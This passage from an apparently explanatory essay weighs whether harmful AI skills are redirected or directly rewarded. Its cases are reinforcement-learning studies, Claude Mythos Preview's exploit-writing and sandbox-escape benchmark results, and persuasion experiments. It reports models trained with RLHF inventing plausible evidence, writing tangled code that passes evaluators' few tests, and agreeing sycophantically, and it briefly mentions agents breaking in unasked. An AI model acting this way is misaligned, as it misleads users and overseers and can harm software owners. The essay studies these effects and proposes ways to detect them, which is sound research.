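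*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At first, training mainly taught the model to present answers in the required format. Its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the format counted, but much less when it did not. Steering the original model with directions that training had strengthened reproduced this gain, raising its score to 19.2%. After 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the presentation.

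That improvement may not have involved new abilities. Du and colleagues identified 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the earlier version solved all 29.

#### A few different choices

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's most likely solutions even more likely. If so, favouring those solutions when sampling from the base model should give the same gain without training. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but favouring likely solutions gave no consistent gain.

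They then let the base model write, replacing its next token with the trained model's only where the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. Training had therefore changed a few choices, each of which affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. This agrees with the result about timing, but the replacement tokens came from the trained model, so the experiment does not show that the base model could have chosen them reliably.

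The mixture also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%). It kept more of the base model's variety, which would explain why it found solutions the trained model no longer reached.

#### New combinations

A model might also learn to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with a task in which models combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 25 from 2, 3 and 5 with (2 + 3) × 5. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and with new arrangements of the steps, which suggests that they were reusing smaller steps in new combinations.

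*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this reuse. Reinforcement learning helped a model solve problems with three to five parts if earlier examples had shown it how to solve two-part problems. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. The paper notes that another study did get models to combine separate skills through reinforcement learning, so it is unclear when a model needs such examples.

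Tasks that require several actions may offer more room for new combinations. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it had to find the director's name and then search for that name. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the original solved 77. They differed on six questions, five of which only the trained model solved.

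The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning teaches new capabilities in such tasks, but these numbers are too small to establish that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three and lost three.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search system. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, and it solved some questions that the original had failed all sixteen times. But sixteen attempts is a small number, since base models in the mathematics studies sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the trained ones.

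The evidence suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Longer training, training on problems the model fails, and tasks that require several actions may add new abilities, but there is less evidence for this. Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and leading systems may behave differently.

Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose a base model writes a working attack on a program once in 200 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in two. The model would have gained the ability in pretraining, but before reinforcement learning few people would have found it useful unless they could test hundreds of attempts automatically.

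### Reuse, harm and intention

These studies support co-option most clearly for the components of a behaviour. In the backtracking case, a direction already present in the base model took on a role it did not have there, so it resembles an exaptation. Backtracking itself is closer to an adaptation, because training favoured it directly. DeepSeek trained the smaller model to imitate R1's solutions, which contain backtracking.

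Developers rely on reuse, so its presence does not show that the new use was unintended. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model could write so many different texts that reinforcement learning from scratch would almost never find one worth rewarding. Pretraining makes the search practical by giving the model a tendency to write sensible answers. Almost anything a model learns afterwards will therefore draw on something it already had, much as Dennett argued that every adaptation comes from an earlier structure.

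Reuse also doesn't show that the new use is harmful. Backtracking helps a model notice a mistake in a proof and try a different method. It could equally help a model that has failed to break into a computer look for another way in. Steering could show that the same direction contributes in both cases, but researchers would have to look at the task to know which use was harmful. They would need the training tasks and their scores to find out whether training had rewarded the break-in.

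## Did skill at cyberattacks come from training on ordinary programming?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Largely for that reason, the company did not release the model to the public. Instead, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

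In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote of the model's skill at cyberattacks, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also make the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, Mythos Preview is a real case of a skill that training favoured for one kind of task and that also serves another.

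Anthropic's statement does not rule out security tasks in training. A model might be trained to find and repair vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use, without being explicitly trained to attack. A news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, goes further, claiming that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, but Anthropic's words do not support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data only broadly, as public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text from other models. It then mentions "substantial post-training" without listing the tasks.

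The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning. The argument for this is circumstantial. Cyberattacks suit reinforcement learning because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already trained models on programming tasks and tested them on attacks, so it could have turned the tests into training tasks fairly easily. The model also improved much more at attacking than at most other things, and sudden gains in a single skill often come from training aimed at that skill.

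### How much the model improved

The clearest improvement was in writing exploits, which use a vulnerability to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Carlini and colleagues tested this with vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment.

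Two newer benchmarks allow comparisons with other companies' models. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark measures skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. An automatic grader checks for 16 capabilities in five stages. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make V8 run any instructions they choose.

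Each model had three attempts at each vulnerability, with up to 300 turns of thinking and acting per attempt. Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities in the main test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 21, which includes a second version of the test in which the model was reminded to use its remaining turns well. No other model reached the last stage in either version, though GPT-5.5 reached it on one vulnerability when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own programming software.

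The other benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the V8 JavaScript engine, and other widely used programs. The model has two hours to run unauthorised code on a target and retrieve a secret string as proof. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, counting only successes that used the intended vulnerability.

ExploitGym's standard test switches off some defences that real software has. It also includes impossible tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow the attack the task requires. By that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on about a quarter of the possible tasks.

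Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although Lee and Brumley checked the ExploitBench results. The British government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could attack a well-defended one.

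Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. Organisations reported many more vulnerabilities once they had access to it, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

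Mythos Preview's clearest gain was in building exploits, which repairing a program does not require. This is some evidence that it was trained directly in attack, but not strong evidence, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and so had less room to improve there. Writing an exploit also uses general skills, such as working out how a program handles memory and keeping track of a long series of experiments.

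In all these tests, the model was instructed to attack, so they measure only its ability to do so. In 2026, AI agents carried out break-ins without such instructions, which raises the separate question of whether models are inclined to attack.

### Can general improvement produce a sudden jump?

An exploit usually fails unless every step works, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase the number of finished exploits. This weakens the argument for direct training, which depends on the assumption that a general improvement would raise most scores by similar amounts.

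Suppose an attack has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

P = pⁿ

The table compares a model that succeeds at 66% of steps with one that succeeds at 84%:

| Steps in the attack | Success at 66% per step | Success at 84% per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 84% | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 12.5% | 41.8% | 3.3 times |
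| 10 | 1.6% | 17.5% | 11 times |

The second model would look moderately better on a test that scored each step separately, but eleven times better on one that counted only finished ten-step attacks. The two step rates are illustrative, chosen to make the last row resemble the ExploitGym results, where Opus 4.6 succeeded on 1.7% of all tasks and Mythos Preview on 17.5%. Real attacks vary in length and their steps are not equally hard, so the actual step rates could be quite different.

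The same effect appeared in a real test on the AI Security Institute's simulated network. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's average was less than 40% higher, but the number of complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

Mythos Preview's general abilities had also improved unusually fast. Anthropic combines many tests into an index of general capability, modelled on one from Epoch AI. The index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the company took the trend to have changed. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but did not publish the details. The index has a large margin of error for this model, partly because few of the tests were hard enough for it. Still, the faster rise suggests that the jump in cyber skill came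 with a broader improvement.

The calculation shows that a jump in finished attacks does not require training aimed at attacks. It does not show that Anthropic's explanation is correct, because direct practice at attacks would also improve the individual steps and could produce the same jump.

### Which steps improved most?

ExploitBench records how far each attempt got, which shows where the improvement occurred. V8 has a *sandbox*, a barrier meant to stop an attacker from using a flaw in the engine to access the rest of the program's memory. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, in the main test. Each percentage is out of the vulnerabilities that reached the previous stage.

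| Stage | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the patch had changed | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 24 (59%) | 37 (90%) |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 12 (50%) | 35 (95%) |
| Got past the sandbox | 0 (0%) | 21 (60%) |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 0 | 18 (86%) |

Mythos Preview did better at every stage after the first, as one would expect from a general improvement, but its gains were uneven. Opus 4.7 never got past the sandbox in the 12 cases where it had the chance, while Mythos Preview did so 60% of the time. At that success rate, a model would fail all 12 times in only about one in 60,000 such tests. The largest gain was therefore in getting past the sandbox, which ordinary programming seldom involves.

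That fits direct training but does not rule out a general improvement. Lee and Brumley found that most of the time in successful attempts went to the last two stages. Getting past the sandbox may therefore require many smaller steps, and the calculation above would apply to those too.

The publicly available models did best with certain flaws where the relevant code is short and self-contained. They did poorly with flaws in V8's compiler, which translates programs into faster machine instructions. Exploiting these requires reasoning about several rounds of translation and when each one happens, which Lee and Brumley think most of the models could not do. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds of flaw. Understanding a compiler is an advanced programming skill, so these results slightly favour Anthropic's explanation, although broad practice at attacks might have had the same result.

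In one case, Mythos Preview used a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another researcher and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying there was no public information about that specific technique. The model was therefore probably not copying a published exploit, but it could have learned to devise new ones from either kind of training.

### What happened when a company did train for it?

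OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes this programming model as the company's first "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If direct training reliably and greatly improves the skill it targets, GPT-5.3-Codex should be much better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) does not show a clear jump of this kind. Some of the tests came from Irregular, a security company that evaluated the model.

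| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |
| Simulated attacks on networks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Scenarios on simulated networks, solved at least once in 16 trials (OpenAI) | 53% | 80% |

The model improved most at long operations on networks, not at finding vulnerabilities. Its score on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks such as using office software, also rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. A general improvement in operating computers may therefore explain much of the gain on networks.

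OpenAI's results for capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model attacks a practice system to find a hidden string, are harder to interpret. The system card reports no material change on professional-level challenges, while the launch announcement shows a rise from 67.4% to 77.6%. The system card counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If the announcement gives the average result of a single attempt, both documents could be right, and the model would have become more reliable without solving many new challenges.

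In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI also reported three large jumps in its models' performance on its professional capture-the-flag test, beginning with GPT-5-Codex. All three came before the first model that OpenAI says it directly trained to find vulnerabilities. The company wrote that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity", and Anthropic made a similar observation four months later.

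The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI does not say how much vulnerability training GPT-5.3-Codex received, and a small amount might have had little effect. The earlier models may also have practised other security tasks. Finding vulnerabilities is also not the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most. Even so, OpenAI's experience gives little support to the idea that a large improvement in a skill shows that the model was trained for it.

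### Could both explanations be right?

Training a model directly on cyberattacks would require some existing skill, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. A model like Opus 4.6 would have succeeded too rarely on the Firefox exploits to learn much from them. If its two successes came in 400 attempts, a batch of eight would contain a success only about 4% of the time. Developers would probably have to start with easier attacks, which the model could already manage using what it had learned from programming and from text about security.

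In that case, ordinary training would have produced a weak ability to attack, and direct training would then have improved it. The improvement would resemble a secondary adaptation, such as the extra gene copies that helped Lenski's bacteria grow on citrate.

GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example. If its predecessors' skill at cyberattacks came mainly from training on general programming, the later training to find vulnerabilities adapted that skill to a use it already had. OpenAI intended this training to help defenders, but if it made the model better at finding flaws, it may have helped attackers too.

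The history of a skill can therefore differ between versions of a model. An early version might carry out an attack using a skill that training had rewarded only in programming, while a later version might carry out the same attack after training had rewarded that skill in practice attacks. Nobody has published enough about Mythos Preview's training to show whether it included a second stage with practice attacks.

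### What evidence would settle it?

Anthropic's statement comes from people with access to the facts, while the case for direct training is inferred from the results. That favors Anthropic's explanation, but outsiders can't check it without more information.

The most useful record would be a list of the training tasks and how the company scored them. If none of the tasks involved security, the case for direct training would fail. The scoring matters because a task's name can be misleading. For example, a developer might call a task "repair" even though the model gets credit only if it first exploits the flaw to prove that it is dangerous, so the task would also reward exploitation. The record would also need to cover the pretraining text, since a model can learn about attacks by reading about them.

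If Mythos Preview's training included security tasks, Anthropic could check whether the model's attack skill appeared before or after those tasks began. It saved snapshots of the model during training and could measure programming and attack skill in each one. If both rose together before the security tasks began, that would support Anthropic's explanation. If attack skill rose sharply after they began while programming skill changed little, direct training would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would have to score each step of an attack separately, because the number of finished exploits can jump even when the underlying skills improve steadily. They should also give the early snapshots many attempts, to catch rare successes.

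One such comparison already exists. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the improvement therefore came between the two versions, but we can't tell whether training on programming tasks or security tasks was responsible without knowing what Anthropic trained the model on during that time.

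The strongest evidence would come from training a second model in the same way, but with other programming tasks in place of the security tasks. Comparing its skill at writing exploits with Mythos Preview's would show whether the security tasks were necessary. Researchers could save money by starting from a snapshot taken after pretraining and repeating only the later stages. Training a smaller model would be even cheaper, but it might fail at exploits because it lacked general skill, regardless of which tasks it was trained on.

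They would also need to decide which tasks to remove. Removing only practice attacks would test whether the model needed them. Removing vulnerability repair as well would test whether programming without any security work was enough. Anthropic says it gave outside reviewers extra detail about the research behind the model's general gains, so it may be able to share its training records the same way, without publishing them.

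## Is harmful persuasion a redirected skill or a rewarded one?

Harmful persuasion can be either a redirected skill or a rewarded one. A general-purpose model can argue for almost anything as soon as a user asks, but a model can also learn to mislead people because its training rewards convincing answers, true or not. Researchers know more about where harmful persuasion comes from than about the origin of Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks, because they have trained models with and without a reward for convincing people and compared the results.

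### Explaining, persuading and deceiving

A model that learns to explain things well learns much of what it needs to persuade. When a doctor explains to a patient how a vaccine works, she has to choose the facts that matter, put them in a sensible order, and guess what he will misunderstand. To persuade him to get the vaccine, she does much the same things, but she chooses facts that support getting it and prepares for objections as well as confusion.

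A good liar needs many of the same skills as an honest persuader, because a lie also has to be clear and fit what the listener already knows. Honest persuasion differs from deception in how the speaker treats the truth. A doctor persuades her patient with accurate information if her claims are true and relevant, but deceives him if she tries to make him believe something false.

Many cases fall between the two. A speaker can mislead people with true facts by leaving out others, or state a falsehood by mistake. A model's intent is also hard to establish, so researchers usually measure something simpler, such as how many of the model's claims are accurate or how often people accept its wrong answers.

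### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, then discussed it with a model told to argue for that position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the result with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

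To isolate the effect of a model's size, the team took open models with very different amounts of pretraining and trained them all further on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. They also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, a second model learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

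| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Did it reward persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining (open models) | 1.8 | No |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | 3.5 | Unknown |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, which could be chance | Yes |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 | Yes |
| The same method with companies' own models | 0.6 | Yes |
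| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | No, it changed only the instructions |
| Using personal details about the participant | 0.4 | In some versions |

The models had most of their persuasive effect before any training to persuade. In a later manuscript of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that before they added the persuasion score, the open models shifted opinion by 7.3 points and the companies' models by 9.8.

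Choosing the best of several replies also leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. It can only select replies the chatbot could already write, so the extra 2.3 points came from using an existing ability more reliably. Short runs of reinforcement learning seem to do something similar for mathematics. The gain could still matter in practice, because it made Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

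However, the ordinary training also included persuasion. Pretraining text normally includes speeches, advertisements and opinion columns, and a model gets better at predicting them by learning how people argue. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is even harder to interpret, because the researchers attribute it to post-training but could not see what OpenAI had changed. The newer version might have learned to explain things better, or its training might have favoured answers that people found convincing.

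The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, which is close to explaining. That instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known campaign techniques, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

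### Were the false claims what persuaded people?

The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies by their predicted effect lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open models.

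Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether false information helps to persuade. One large model was no more persuasive when they told it to use fabricated information than when they told it to use real information. Across all their experiments, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims.

Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of saying more. In Sober's terms, the scoring method produced selection for replies that change minds, and selection of the inaccurate claims that came with them. But the test with fabricated information was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A model that lied much more often might have had a different effect.

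Even if the falsehoods are a by-product of rewarding persuasion, listeners may still come away with false beliefs, and the developer would get a less accurate model without having rewarded inaccuracy.

### Models against expert persuaders

The 2025 study suggested that models might outdo even elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the team later added a follow-up survey from September.

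In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or a leading commercial model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The models received instructions to argue using information but no further training. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

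| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
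| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. The two rows for debaters use slightly different comparisons. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

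The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a similar message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage came mainly from supplying information quickly, which is also useful for answering questions or teaching, and it did not seem to have a rhetorical gift that the debaters lacked.

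In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for tactics closer to pressure, such as leading them from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings are weak evidence of manipulation, since participants rated the AI higher on every tactic in the survey and may have done so because they had just given money.

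The study has other limits. Its participants were paid volunteers who talked with strangers by text and risked at most £1. Neither side could paste in prepared text, which may have slowed the humans more than the AI. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

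Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In both studies, the researchers chose the goal and told the model to pursue it. The results show that a user can turn a general-purpose model into a strong persuader with an instruction, so dangerous persuasion does not require training aimed at it. They do not show that the models would try to change people's minds unasked, and they leave open whether the companies had already rewarded persuasive answers. If people can't recognise false claims, a company that trains a model on their approval may reward misleading answers without knowing it.

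### When training rewards a convincing wrong answer

Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which the score comes from a reward model that has learned to imitate people's ratings. The risk is easy to see if an answer counts as either right or wrong and a rater either approves it or not. The share of answers that raters approve is then:

approval = a × c + (1 − a) × w

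Here a is the share of answers that are right, c is how often raters approve a right answer, and w is how often they approve a wrong one.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 60%. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, the rate rises to 72.5%. It would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81% to get the same increase by being right more often. The approval score is the same either way, and making wrong answers more convincing may be much easier.

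*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models of about 7 billion parameters, which are now well behind the leading systems. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve set problems.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming tasks, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest available tests. The researchers chose this score to imitate their human evaluators, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

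They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each story question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
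|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness alone does not explain the increase in approvals.

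The models misled people in ways that suited how people checked their work. Before training, the story model already invented evidence, though it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented plausible quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

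In a further experiment, the researchers trained models again but rewarded them only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the rise in accepted wrong answers was much smaller than under the original rewards. This suggests that the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, were mainly responsible for the misleading answers.

These results show that training itself rewarded the models' misleading answers, because it rewarded answers for being convincing and many convincing answers were wrong. The skill was not entirely new, since the story model had invented evidence before. Its later improvement resembles a secondary adaptation, because the reward favoured changes that made an existing behaviour more effective.

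### How realistic was the experiment?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that serious bugs may explain much of this result. They found that the code for the story questions cut each story to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000, so in most cases the model could not have known the answer. During training, the reward models did not see the stories at all. When they reran the original code, the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

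They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a model that could read whole stories and reason before answering, and with a reward model that also saw the relevant text. This time the reward and the accuracy rose together. When they hid most of the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the earlier result. The older model or the lack of written reasoning probably contributed too.

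Their replication covered one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators. In the programming task they found milder flaws, such as cut-off descriptions for about 30% of the programming problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The original researchers reply that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model so that the task would imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

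The missing text matters because a model without access to the story can do little to raise a, the share of right answers in the formula for approval. It can therefore gain approval only by making all its answers more convincing. The criticism makes the experiment a clearer example of a model being rewarded for misleading people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in practice.

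### Telling users what they want to hear

A model can also gain approval by agreeing with people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that they define the term in different ways. Some mean any agreement with a user's views at the expense of accuracy, while others include a search system that favours sources on the user's side. A sycophantic model usually does not change the user's mind, so it does not persuade in the usual sense, but it can still mislead by confirming a false belief.

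Language models often agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users added a remark such as "I believe the answer is X", where X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. The paper also cites evidence that people trust sycophantic models more and consider them less biased. If raters react the same way, they will give sycophantic answers higher scores.

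*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training could reward sycophancy. When people prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. The more strongly developers then train a model to raise its reward score, the more it may agree with false assumptions. A model's sycophancy alone doesn't show that this training rewarded it, because the effect depends on what the raters prefer, and models also learn from pretraining text in which people often agree with each other.

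*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small number of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model starts its answer. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. The models could therefore still find the right answer, but the user's opinion was pulling them away from it.

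These heads might have a harmless origin, since a helpful model has to keep track of what a user believes, for instance to correct a misunderstanding. Researchers could look for the same heads in a pre-RLHF version of the model, as Ward and colleagues did with the backtracking direction. If the heads were already there and represented the user's opinions without making the model agree, later training probably put existing components to a new use.

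### How to tell a redirected skill from a rewarded one

Imagine two models that can each get people to accept 65% of their wrong answers. The first learned to explain things accurately, but a fraudster has told it to defend a false claim. The second answers ordinary questions, but it learned from hurried raters who approved whatever sounded right, so its users get convincing wrong answers that nobody asked for. Someone reading a sample of the wrong answers might not be able to tell which model wrote them.

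One test is to remove the instruction to persuade and ask both models questions they cannot answer, such as questions about a document with missing pages. The first model should admit that it does not know, or at least argue no harder than usual. The second is likely to invent support for a guess. This test can show that the models' dispositions differ, but not why, since a model can also learn to mislead people from the text it was trained on or from being rewarded for other behaviour.

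The details of the misleading answers give better evidence about the cause. Answers that exploit particular raters' weaknesses suggest that those raters' approval shaped them, just as a feather's hooklets suggest selection for flight. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study fit this pattern, because they passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. If a model's wrong answers are equally convincing to people who check them in different ways, a general skill at explaining is a more likely source.

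Developers can test the reward more directly. They can take a question with a known answer and have the reward model score a right answer and a wrong one, each in a well-argued and a poorly argued version. If the well-argued wrong answer outscores the poorly argued right one, training on that reward would favour misleading answers whenever the truth is hard to find or explain. They would also need to check how often such answers came up in training, because a flawed reward can't reinforce answers the model never tried.

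The most convincing test is to repeat the training from a snapshot taken before it began, but reward only correct answers, as Wen and colleagues did. Evaluators would then judge both versions' answers to questions that both get wrong, with neither version told to persuade. If the version trained for correctness misleads evaluators much less often, the original reward was a cause. If both versions and the snapshot mislead them equally often, the skill came from earlier training. A result in between would mean that the model already had some ability to mislead and that the reward improved it.

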